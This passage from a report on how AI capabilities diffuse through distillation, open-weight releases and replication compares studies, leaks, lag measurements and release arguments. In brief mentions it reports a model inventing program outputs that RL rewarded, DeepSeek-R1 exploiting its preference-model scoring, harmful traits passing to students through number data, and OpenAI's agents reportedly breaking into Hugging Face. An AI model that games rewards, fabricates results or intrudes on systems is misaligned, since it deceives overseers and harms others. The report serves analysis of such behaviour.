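Only 53.6 percent of the 1,000 traces ended in an answer that the researchers' grading model accepted as correct. If nearly half the answers were wrong, the student can't have gained much from the answers themselves. Guha and colleagues found that filtering out wrong answers made no significant difference, which supports the same conclusion. The student seems to have learned how to work through a problem by trying an approach, checking the result and starting again if necessary. *Continually self-improving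 AI* (2026), a later account of the same experiment, takes the result to mean that the ability to reason was already latent in the pretrained weights.

The s1 result fits what Gudibande and colleagues said about fine-tuning two years earlier, though the two results look contradictory. The 2023 LLaMA model had little mathematical ability for fine-tuning to draw out, while Qwen2.5-32B had a lot. The s1 student was also tested on the skill it had been trained on, which makes it closer to the experiment with 6,000 factual questions than to the attempt to copy ChatGPT as a whole.

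The student trained on 1,000 examples scored lower on AIME 2024 than DeepSeek's student of the same size, which was trained on 800,000 and scored 72.6 percent, though DeepSeek's student also learned from a stronger teacher. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Muennighoff and colleagues later made an improved version, s1.1, in which they replaced the Gemini traces with traces from DeepSeek-R1. They leave open whether 1,000 examples could ever be enough to match DeepSeek's student.

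### Does copying beat learning by trial?

DeepSeek also tested whether its 32-billion-parameter student could have learned as much without a teacher. It trained the same base model with more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, programming and science problems. That model scored 47.0 percent on AIME 2024, against 72.6 percent for the distilled model. The distilled model also led by 2.7 points on MATH-500, 7.1 on GPQA Diamond and 17.0 on LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek concluded that small models trained by RL alone need enormous computing power and may still do worse than distilled ones.

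Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They trained eight base models with RL and, separately, by distillation on the same questions. RL scored higher for seven of the eight. For the five smallest models, they also tried distillation followed by RL, which beat either method alone. The table gives average scores, in percent, on three sets of mathematics problems.

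| Base model | Before training | Distillation | RL | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | – |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
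| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 | – |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |

The one exception comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of solving problems by writing a computer program and then making up the program's output. The made-up output is often right, so RL rewarded the habit. Distillation on the teacher's traces, which contained no programs, removed the habit.

The two studies probably disagree mostly because they used different teachers. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, and RL works very well on a model of that size. In an earlier DeepSeek experiment, RL alone raised the same base model's AIME 2024 score from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The 32-billion-parameter base model reached only 47.0 percent with a similar method, so R1's traces must have contained many solutions that the smaller model was unlikely to find by itself. Javaheri and colleagues usually used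 a 14-billion-parameter teacher from the same RL framework as the models they compared with the students. Such a teacher can show a 7-billion-parameter student fewer solutions that it would not find through its own RL.

The amount of data differed too. DeepSeek trained its student models for two or three passes over 800,000 selected examples. Javaheri and colleagues trained theirs for one pass, with one trace per question, so that distillation and RL would use the same questions. This makes the comparison of methods fair, but a real distiller can buy as many answers as its budget allows.

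The tests also favoured different abilities. Javaheri and colleagues limited answers to 2,048 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem on a collection of 2024 mathematics contests. A student model that has learned to search and check at length can't do much of either within that limit.

Problem difficulty also matters for RL, because RL can only strengthen solutions that a model sometimes finds. DeepSeek's early RL runs on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve AIME scores. DeepSeek had more success with a 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in mathematics, which reached 22.3 percent, compared with 7.9 percent for the ordinary tuned version. The small models in the 2026 study mostly faced easier questions, so they would have earned rewards more often.

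RL's lead over distillation also varied with the base model, and neither study explains why. It was only 1 to 4.5 points on the four general Qwen models, but 28 points on Llama 3.1. The teacher was also a Qwen model, and students from the same family may have been better suited to learning from it. Nobody has yet varied the teacher, data, base model and tests one at a time, so any estimate of how much each contributes is a judgement.

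For the spread of capabilities, it matters more that distillation and RL work well together. Javaheri and colleagues measured this with pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in *k* attempts. A model that solves a problem in 2 percent of attempts has a pass@1 of 0.02 but a pass@128 of 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or about 0.92. Distillation raised pass@k more than RL did at high *k*, while RL raised pass@1 more. So distillation gives the student solutions it can occasionally produce, and RL then makes it produce them reliably. Part of the reason is that copying a teacher's text shifts some of the student's probability onto wrong answers, while RL concentrates it on answers that earn a reward.

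DeepSeek trained its student models without RL, although it said that adding RL could improve them substantially. The scores in the first table are therefore probably lower than a developer could reach by training on the same 800,000 examples and then adding RL.

### When a stronger teacher doesn't help

Researchers have often found that a student model learns less from a very strong teacher than from a moderately strong one, which they call the capacity gap. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied it in pretraining, with students that matched the teacher's token probabilities over large amounts of text. They fitted a formula that predicts the student's performance from its size, the amount of training text and the quality of the teacher. As the teacher improves, the student improves up to a point and then gets worse. They attribute this to a difference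 in what the two models can learn, not just in their size.

They also found that distillation beats ordinary pretraining up to a certain compute budget, which grows with the student's size, if the teacher already exists or will serve many students. A developer that would have to train a teacher just to produce one student should train the student directly. Someone copying a commercial model meets the first condition, because another company has already paid for the teacher. But the advantage shrinks as the copier's own compute budget grows, so distillation should help a developer with few chips more than one with many. An API customer who gets only text can't follow their method exactly, and the thresholds would differ.

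*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) re-examines students fine-tuned on reasoning traces, also called chains of thought. Earlier studies compared students with one another after distillation without checking how well each had done before it. The paper adds that check, using the earlier data, six Qwen2.5 students with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and five mathematics tests. In most cases distillation had lowered the student's score, so the earlier studies had largely been comparing how much each teacher lowered it.

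This seems to conflict with s1, where training on a thousand traces nearly doubled the AIME score of one of the same students. The choice of questions may explain the difference. Kajitsuka and colleagues used data from a standard set of training problems, which recent models can often solve already, while the s1 team removed every question its student could answer. Extra training on familiar problems may teach a model little and disrupt what it already does well. Kajitsuka and colleagues found some support for this explanation, since students whose weights changed less also lost less, but they treat the cause as an open question.

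They then tried 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers had led the students by more than 30 points, and most students now improved. When the two teachers compared had 14 and 72 billion parameters, distillation reliably helped on 11 tasks. Eight of these showed signs of a capacity gap, meaning that the smallest students did better with the weaker teacher. When one teacher wrote short traces and the other wrote long ones, only 2 of 10 tasks showed such signs. Where the teachers' own scores differed widely, the stronger teacher's students did as well or better.

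Kajitsuka and colleagues attribute most of the stronger teacher's advantage to its solving more problems and so supplying more correct examples. Their test sets were small, and most results come from single runs. When they repeated four tasks three times each, they found no consistent capacity gap. The gap looks real but modest, and a provider could not rely on it to protect a model from copying just because that model is far ahead of its imitators.

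*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looked for the gap within individual solutions. The researchers gave a student model the first 25, 50 or 75 percent of a correct solution written by a stronger model and had it try four times to finish from each point. The share of successful attempts, averaged over 1,000 solutions, was 71.0 percent for a student with 0.6 billion parameters, 85.5 percent for one with 1.7 billion and 91.9 percent for one with 4 billion. Even when given 75 percent of the solution, the smallest student sometimes failed to finish it.

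Most of the improvement came from the half of the solutions that had given the smallest student the most trouble. Success on these rose from 48.0 to 84.8 percent between the smallest and largest students, and on the easier half only from 94.0 to 99.1. (The researchers sorted the solutions by how the smallest student did, so a part of the rise on the harder half may be chance evening out.)

They also trained each student to match the full token probabilities of a teacher one size larger. On a set of olympiad problems, the 0.6-billion-parameter student gained 4.3 points, the 1.7-billion student gained 2.6, and the 4-billion student gained nothing. But the training problems came from school mathematics, and the largest student may have had little left to learn from them.

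### Do students reason or mimic?

A student model can reach the right answer but use its reasoning trace differently from its teacher. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this on the six student models DeepSeek published, in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*. The title's first idiom refers to a man who tried to copy how people walked in the city of Handan, failed, and forgot his own way of walking. The second describes a dye that is bluer than the plant it comes from.

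Earlier work found that models trained by RL tend to write longer traces for problems that take people longer to solve. Hu and colleagues measured the correlation between trace length and human response time on problems in arithmetic, logic, relational reasoning and everyday causal judgement. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.64. Its students averaged 0.34, below the 0.53 for ordinary tuned versions of their base models, which had not been trained on R1's traces.

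The students also used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as those ordinary versions. Hu and colleagues infer that a student lengthens every answer by a fixed factor, regardless of the problem's difficulty. In their view, RL rewards a long trace only when it leads to a correct answer, while fine-tuning trains the student to copy crucial steps and empty phrases equally.

There are two reasons to be careful with the factor of 2.44. It comes from averages, which can't show what a model does on a particular problem. Also, DeepSeek started five of its six students from versions without general instruction tuning, but Hu and colleagues compared the students with versions that had it, so some of the difference in correlation could come from that tuning rather than distillation.

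A student can also reason well without distributing its effort as people do. The students answered 90.0 percent of the problems correctly on average, against 85.7 percent for the comparison models. On syllogisms, the averages were 96.4 and 83.9 percent. "Mimicry" is therefore a fair description of how the students use tokens, but it is misleading about their ability. The extra tokens make a copied model more expensive to run, which could matter to someone who wants to run many copies at once.

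### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can also pick up traits that the teacher's text doesn't mention. In one experiment, they gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, this student named the owl about 12 percent of the time before the training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards.

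Students also acquired undesirable traits. When the researchers used a teacher they had trained into harmful behaviour, students trained only on its numbers began to give harmful answers to ordinary questions, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with sinister associations.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason. If two models start from the same weights and the first then changes slightly, training the second to imitate it moves the second's weights in a similar direction, whatever the inputs. The numbers carry traces of the teacher's weights that influence only a model with nearly the same weights.

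Someone who distils a competitor's closed model usually starts from a different base model, so this effect should be small. It is a bigger concern within one company, which may train each new version on the outputs of the last, and among the many models derived from one published base. In those cases, checking the training text for unwanted content would not be enough to keep a trait out.

### How close a student gets

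On a narrow skill, a good student can nearly match its teacher. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, about a twentieth the size of R1, scored 3 points below it on MATH-500 and 7 below it on AIME 2024. The s1 student solved one fewer AIME problem than Gemini, but an error in Google's API kept Muennighoff and colleagues from comparing the two on their other tests. None of these experiments showed a student matching its teacher on every kind of task, and the attempt to do so with ChatGPT failed.

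A student model rarely surpasses its teacher by imitation alone. A 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 97.7 percent on Hu and colleagues' relational problems, compared with R1's 94.2 percent, but the difference is about three questions. RL after distillation gives the student a better chance because it rewards solving the problem rather than resembling the teacher.

According to Javaheri and colleagues, DeepSeek went through three rounds of fine-tuning a model on examples, improving it with RL and using the improved model to produce better examples. DeepSeek-R1 solved 34 percent of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench, twice as many as DeepSeek's first RL-trained model, which had used no examples. This suggests that a company that started such a cycle with a competitor's outputs could end up ahead of the model it had copied, at least on problems that a computer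 can check. It would need a good base model and enough chips for the RL, and DeepSeek expects that going beyond human ability will take stronger base models and more RL.

Imitation passes on factual knowledge worst. A few thousand answers contain only a few thousand facts, and the ChatGPT copies lost accuracy on factual questions they had not trained on. R1's students also lagged in everyday judgement in Hu and colleagues' tests. On stories that called for common-sense causal reasoning, R1 scored 88.9 percent and its students averaged 67.1, hardly better than the comparison models' 64.8. Three of the six students scored lower than the models they were compared with.

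Smaller student models keep less of the harder skills. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student was only 1.5 points behind the 32-billion one on MATH-500, but 13 points behind on GPQA Diamond, 17 on AIME and almost 20 on LiveCodeBench. Agent tasks, where an early mistake affects everything after it, are probably harder still for small students. The number of answers a distiller has bought is therefore a poor measure of what it has gained. Estimating that also requires knowing which base models the distiller has, how large they are, and how much RL it can afford.

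## Open weights and why a release cannot be recalled

Distillation through an API usually loses some of a model's knowledge and harder skills, but someone who downloads published weights gets the whole model at once. Published weights count as open even if the licence restricts their use.

### What people do with published weights

Developers usually upload the weights file to Hugging Face, a website that hosts models. Other people download it, and some put copies, called mirrors, on other servers. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters and would take up about 563 gigabytes when compressed. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that in about 75 minutes. The developer can later delete the original but has no list of the copies.

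The usual form of compression is quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. Developers often train with 16 bits per weight. A 4-bit version splits the weights into small blocks, picks a step size *s* for each block and replaces every weight *w* with a whole number *k* between −8 and 7, so that

w ≈ s × k

If the largest weight in a block is 0.7 and the step is 0.1, a weight of 0.34 becomes 3 steps, or 0.3. Storing a 16-bit step size for every 32 weights adds half a bit to each 4-bit weight, so each weight takes 4.5 bits instead of 16. The rounding usually makes the model slightly worse. Users often don't have to do the rounding themselves. For example, Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) offers a ready-made 4-bit version of a model called Inkling-Small.

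Fine-tuning needs more memory than running a model. Adjusting every weight with a standard method takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 16 terabytes for a trillion of them. Low-rank adaptation is much cheaper because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

*W* is a table of *d* × *d* weights. The correction is built from two smaller tables: *B*, with *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A*, with *r* rows and *d* columns. With *d* = 7,168 and *r* = 16, *W* holds 51.4 million weights and the correction holds 229,000, less than half a percent as many. People can share the correction as a small separate file.

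Models can now do much of the work of fine-tuning themselves. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, released the open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. In a demonstration that accompanied *Inkling* (2026), the company asked the model to fine-tune itself to never use the letter "e". Inkling generated the training examples, ran the fine-tuning and tested the result. Built-in safeguards do not bind anyone who has a model's weights, because that person can change any weight.

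Two models fine-tuned from the same base can also be merged without further training. If *W*₀ is the base and *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the fine-tuned versions, a merged model is

W = W₀ + a(W₁ − W₀) + b(W₂ − W₀)

where *a* and *b* set how much of each change to keep. Sometimes the result has both skills and sometimes it is worse at both, so people try several values and test them.

Anyone who has the weights can also use the model to train other models, with full access to its token probabilities and no provider to see the prompts or close the account.

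Each of these steps produces a derived model that others can build on. Alibaba said in April 2025 that developers had made more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face from its Qwen series. Such counts depend on uploaders naming the parent model, and they include compressed copies but leave out private models. They are better evidence of how widely a model has spread than of how many new capabilities exist.

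### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta made a limited release of LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted a noncommercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the message board 4chan. People who download a file through BitTorrent also send pieces of it to others, so there was no central server for Meta to shut down.

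Meta sent takedown requests to websites, including GitHub. This made the files a little harder to find, but people who already had them kept them. A week after the leak, Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop with 4-bit weights. By the end of March, a group of university researchers had fine-tuned LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations to make a model called Vicuna. The licence did not allow them to pass on Meta's weights, so they published only the differences between their weights and Meta's. Anyone with the original weights, leaked or not, could add the differences to them and get Vicuna.

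In July 2023, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download. The LLaMA leak shows that a large company with a clear legal claim could not get a model back, even though it acted within weeks. We can learn little from the leak about how dangerous an uncontrolled model would be, because LLaMA was far weaker than current models.

### What a developer can still control

A developer can change a model's licence, but the change mainly affects later versions. IBM reports that Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling under Apache 2.0, a common software licence. Apache 2.0 grants a perpetual and irrevocable copyright permission to anyone who follows its terms. A stricter licence may deter a company with customers and assets to lose, but it does little to deter an anonymous user.

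A developer can also stop releasing new versions. Meta has played down Llama in favour of a more proprietary approach, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), but the existing Llama models remain in use, for instance in the 2026 experiments by Javaheri and colleagues. Without updates, a model's knowledge goes out of date, but its users can train it on newer material.

The developer of an open model can't monitor how people use it, ban a user, add a filter to every copy or withdraw it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, makes this point in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible. AISI also counts this permanence as a benefit, because a hospital or company that builds on an open model knows that no provider can change or retire it.

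Most of the developer's control therefore comes before it releases the weights. In November 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* announced a model that customers could at first use only through the company's own service. The company planned to publish the full weights a week later, after outside experts had finished testing the model's safety. During that week it could still have cancelled the release of the weights.

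### An American model with a Chinese teacher

Inkling also shows that American developers learn from open Chinese models. Thinking Machines Lab used other models, including Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) also reports that the lab used data from open models, but in the last phase of training.

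The two accounts are consistent. Thinking Machines Lab pretrained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, explains that the company then began post-training by fine-tuning the model on data generated by open-weight models. Most of the computing power for post-training went into reinforcement learning, in which the model made more than 30 million attempts at tasks.

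It is hard to say how much of Inkling's ability comes from Kimi K2.5, but Inkling has outscored this teacher on at least one test. On a leaderboard where people compare web applications without knowing which model built them, Thinking Machines Lab lists Inkling at 1257 points and Kimi K2.5 at 1185. If the scores work like chess ratings, people would prefer Inkling's application about 60 percent of the time. This fits the earlier evidence that RL after distillation can make a student better than its teacher.

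Moonshot invited this kind of use. Its paper *Kimi K2.5* (2026) says the company released the model's weights so that others could explore, refine and deploy them. Thinking Machines Lab has in turn published Inkling's weights, so other developers can use Inkling as a teacher.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The catch-up lag for open-weight models is the time between a capability's first appearance and its appearance in an open-weight model. The research organisation Epoch AI measured this lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. An earlier study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average of three months.

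"Not significantly better" is an easy standard to meet. Epoch AI recalculated the scores on many random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of them. When Epoch AI required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, released on 7 August 2025) and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released on 18 November 2025). If these were the only closed models, Epoch AI's stricter test would give a lag of five months on that day, because GPT-5 was still the best until 18 November. Counting from GPT-5's release would give more than eight months. Both figures are correct, but the longer one is closer to how long the world had a GPT-5-level model before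 anyone could download one.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag from the first release. It found that the open model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best closed model was still well ahead, scoring 60 points to GLM-5.2's 51.

Public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, though it adds that outside hosting companies may lower open models' private scores by running them badly. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, which hides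 part of their lead.

For cyber capabilities alone, AISI found a lag of four to seven months. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or analysing a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. The attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it comes from fewer tests.

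The lag had been six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, so it seemed to be shrinking. Later results make this less certain. In April 2026, the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2 matched only models that came before them. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean the gap has widened. A reasonable estimate is four to seven months for most purposes, and longer after a sudden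 jump at the frontier.

### The memory needed to run a large model

Having the weights is of little use without a machine that can hold them. The memory they need, in gigabytes, is

memory = parameters (in billions) × bits per weight ÷ 8

The table applies this to four open models. The last column shows how many chips the 4.5-bit version needs if each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, a common size in data centres.

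| Model | Parameters (billions) | At 16 bits (GB) | At 4.5 bits (GB) | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 563 | 8 |
| Inkling | 975 | 1,950 | 548 | 7 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 | 1,188 | 334 | 5 |
| DeepSeek's 32-billion student | 32 | 64 | 18 | 1 |

These figures cover only the weights. A model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and needs more when it serves many users or reads long documents. A server with eight such chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, of which 77 remain after Kimi K2.5's weights are loaded. Universities and medium-sized companies can afford a server like that, but few individuals can.

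A user who can tolerate slow output needs less hardware. Kimi K2.5 uses only 32.86 billion of its parameters for each token, according to NVIDIA, so at 4.5 bits per parameter a computer has to read about 18 gigabytes of weights per token. A workstation with enough ordinary memory, reading 200 gigabytes a second, could produce at most 11 tokens a second. That is fast enough for one person's questions but too slow to run thousands of agents.

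Renting access to an open model is even easier. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with about $85 for the two Claude models. A hosting company can monitor and ban its customers, so a renter faces some of the same controls as an API customer. But many companies can host the same open model, so a banned customer can move to another host.

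The memory needed to run a given capability also falls over time, because developers distil large models into smaller ones. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model fits on a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. Hardware limits therefore mostly delay wide use of a capability rather than prevent it.

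### The argument over release

In the influential paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't withdraw or monitor open models, but argue that openness should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They propose that analysts identify the threat, work out the existing risk and defences, look for evidence of what open models add, assess how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and state their assumptions. When they applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most had not shown how much risk open models added.

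They also say open models support research and new products, are easier to inspect, reduce dependence on a few companies and let more people decide how AI should behave. AISI adds that some safety research, including its own, requires access to weights.

If each release is compared only with the open models already available, every one may look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Twelve releases that each raise the risk by 5 percent would, compounded, raise it by about 80 percent. An analyst can avoid this by also comparing each release with the models available on a fixed date, but then has to decide which earlier releases to count as mistakes.

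The evidence has changed since 2024. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers could do this before AI, but it took scarce skill. If someone used a closed model this way, its provider could at least look for this pattern of use and close accounts.

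Open models help defenders too. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, points out that his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, and he argues that tools that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk, calls the claim overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can, and that developers should not publish dangerous capabilities. The article also says the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risk of frontier models reportedly does not cover open models so far.

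AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare before a capability becomes available without safeguards. How much that helps depends on how fast they act. WannaCry's victims had 59 days to install Microsoft's fix before the attack. A four-month lag is about twice as long, but defenders have to do more than install one update.

Marginal risk and irreversibility are often presented as rival arguments, but a developer needs both to decide whether to wait. Suppose a model has probability *p* of being seriously dangerous, further testing would catch the danger with probability *c*, and a release would then cause harm *H* beyond what other available models already make possible. Delaying for testing is worthwhile if

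p × c × H > cost of the delay

With *p* at 1 percent, *c* at 50 percent and *H* at $10 billion, the left side is $50 million, which would justify a week's delay for almost any model. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are very uncertain, but the formula shows where each argument applies. Testing before release is valuable because the developer can't undo the harm afterwards. *H* is the marginal risk, so it is close to zero if an equally capable open model is already available, and waiting then achieves little. *H* can be very large for the first open model to reach a new level of capability, so the case for caution is strongest for the few developers releasing the most capable open models.

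## Rebuilding a capability from published methods

A developer can also replicate a capability by training its own model, without using the original model's weights or outputs. Replication usually costs more than distilling or downloading a model, but the original developer can't stop it by closing accounts or guarding its files.

A company may try to rebuild a capability only once it knows that the capability is achievable. Suppose a training project costs $50 million and would be worth $200 million if it worked. The project makes sense only if its chance of success is above 25 percent. A company that puts the chance at 10 percent won't try, but it may raise its estimate to 80 percent after a rival demonstrates the capability.

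Published papers contain much of the information needed to rebuild a capability. Experienced staff know the rest, including how to recognise a training run that is going wrong and which published details matter, and they take this knowledge with them when they change employers. Pilz, Heim and Brown thought that job changes had become the main way efficiency improvements spread between frontier developers (*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, 2023).

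### GPT-3 and its public counterparts

In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. It sold access through an API but did not release the weights. Cottier's 2022 case studies for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, trace what other developers did next.

DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, seven months after GPT-3 was published. A deliberate replica, Meta's OPT-175B, took about two years. Meta published it in May 2022 and let approved researchers download its weights. Cottier counts a model as a replica only if its developer trained it from scratch with the same design and it scored within 2 percent of the original. He knew of only one other attempt, by the volunteer group EleutherAI, which had not succeeded. Most developers made small changes to an existing method and ended up with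 a comparable or better model. He found nine such models from before OPT-175B.

OPT-175B, Meta's replica of GPT-3, cost much less than the original. Cottier estimates that the chip time for the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, and that the totals were $49 million and $6 million with experiments and failed runs included. These estimates are rough (the 90 percent range for GPT-3's total runs from $15 million to $130 million), but the difference is large. Meta's core team was also smaller, with 11 people to OpenAI's 25. Meta's chips were up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's had been, and by then researchers had published more of the necessary techniques and software.

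Cottier judged that publicity about GPT-3's abilities did more than anything else to speed up its imitators. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers, but had not realised how useful such a model would be. If OpenAI had not published, he thinks another developer would have made the same discovery about six months later, with a 90 percent range of 1 to 18 months.

For everyone else, the main obstacle was compute, followed by expertise. In a typical project, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries and 31 times as much as collecting the raw text. A larger budget could make up for some missing expertise because it left room for more mistakes. With a total compute budget of $2 million, only the top three to seven AI labs had the people and hardware to replicate GPT-3. With $10 million, about four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have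 been enough.

### From o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The company said that it had trained the model with reinforcement learning and that longer training and longer thinking both improved the results. But it hid the raw reasoning traces and did not publish the detailed training method. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which scored 79.8 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 79.2 percent for OpenAI's December version of o1.

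DeepSeek rebuilt o1's capabilities much faster than Meta had rebuilt GPT-3's, even though OpenAI had disclosed far less about o1. One likely reason is that DeepSeek already had a strong base model and its own RL method, GRPO, which it had published in early 2024. A follower's readiness may therefore matter more than how much the leader publishes.

DeepSeek then published its own recipe. Its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in all. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 the company began with a few thousand cleaner examples and then alternated RL with fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that R1 began to exploit the scoring when trained for too many steps on a learned model of human preferences, so the company used that model only in the final 400 steps of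 the last RL stage. Warnings like this can help a replicator avoid a failed run. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, explains that rewards from fixed rules come first, while the model's reasoning is still fragile, and learned preferences follow once it is solid.

DeepSeek estimated that these stages took 147,000 hours of chip time, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. This excludes training the base model, but DeepSeek had published that model's weights too.

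Outsiders began rebuilding the method within days, when Hugging Face announced Open-R1, a public project to recreate the data and training code that DeepSeek had not released. In March 2025, researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, a modified form of GRPO, with their code and data. They started from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had used in one of its experiments. With plain GRPO, the model scored only 30 percent on AIME 2024, compared with DeepSeek's 47 percent. The researchers had to work out the missing details themselves, and after several changes they reached 50 percent in half as many training steps as DeepSeek. They replicated only the last part of the process, because Alibaba had already trained the base model.

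R1 can't show how well replication works without any distillation. As an earlier section described, the web pages in its base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI models. DeepSeek adds that this data included a lot of mathematics, code and worked reasoning, which helped the base model produce plausible solutions for RL to reinforce. Some of R1's ability may therefore come from OpenAI's models, even if DeepSeek never meant to copy them. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of deliberate distillation.

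As described earlier, DeepSeek used RL to improve a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Alibaba had released that base model in August 2024, a month before o1-preview came out, so it can't have learned from o1's traces. It may still have learned from the answers of older OpenAI models. To rule that out, a developer would have to start from a base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

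### Why more developers can afford the same capability

Pilz and colleagues describe how falling costs spread capabilities. A developer's money buys a number of operations, and its algorithms turn those operations into performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here *i* is the money spent on training compute, *f_h* converts dollars into operations, *f_a* converts operations into performance, and *p* is the performance of the finished model. Better chips improve *f_h*, and better training methods improve *f_a*. Between 2017 and 2021, these improvements cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test from over $1,000 to $5.

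These improvements have two effects. They make a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it, and they let a given budget buy better performance. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect. For example, a capability might first appear in the largest investor's model. Some years later a medium-sized company can afford to train a model with the same capability, and eventually an individual can. By then the largest investor has used the same improvements to train something better.

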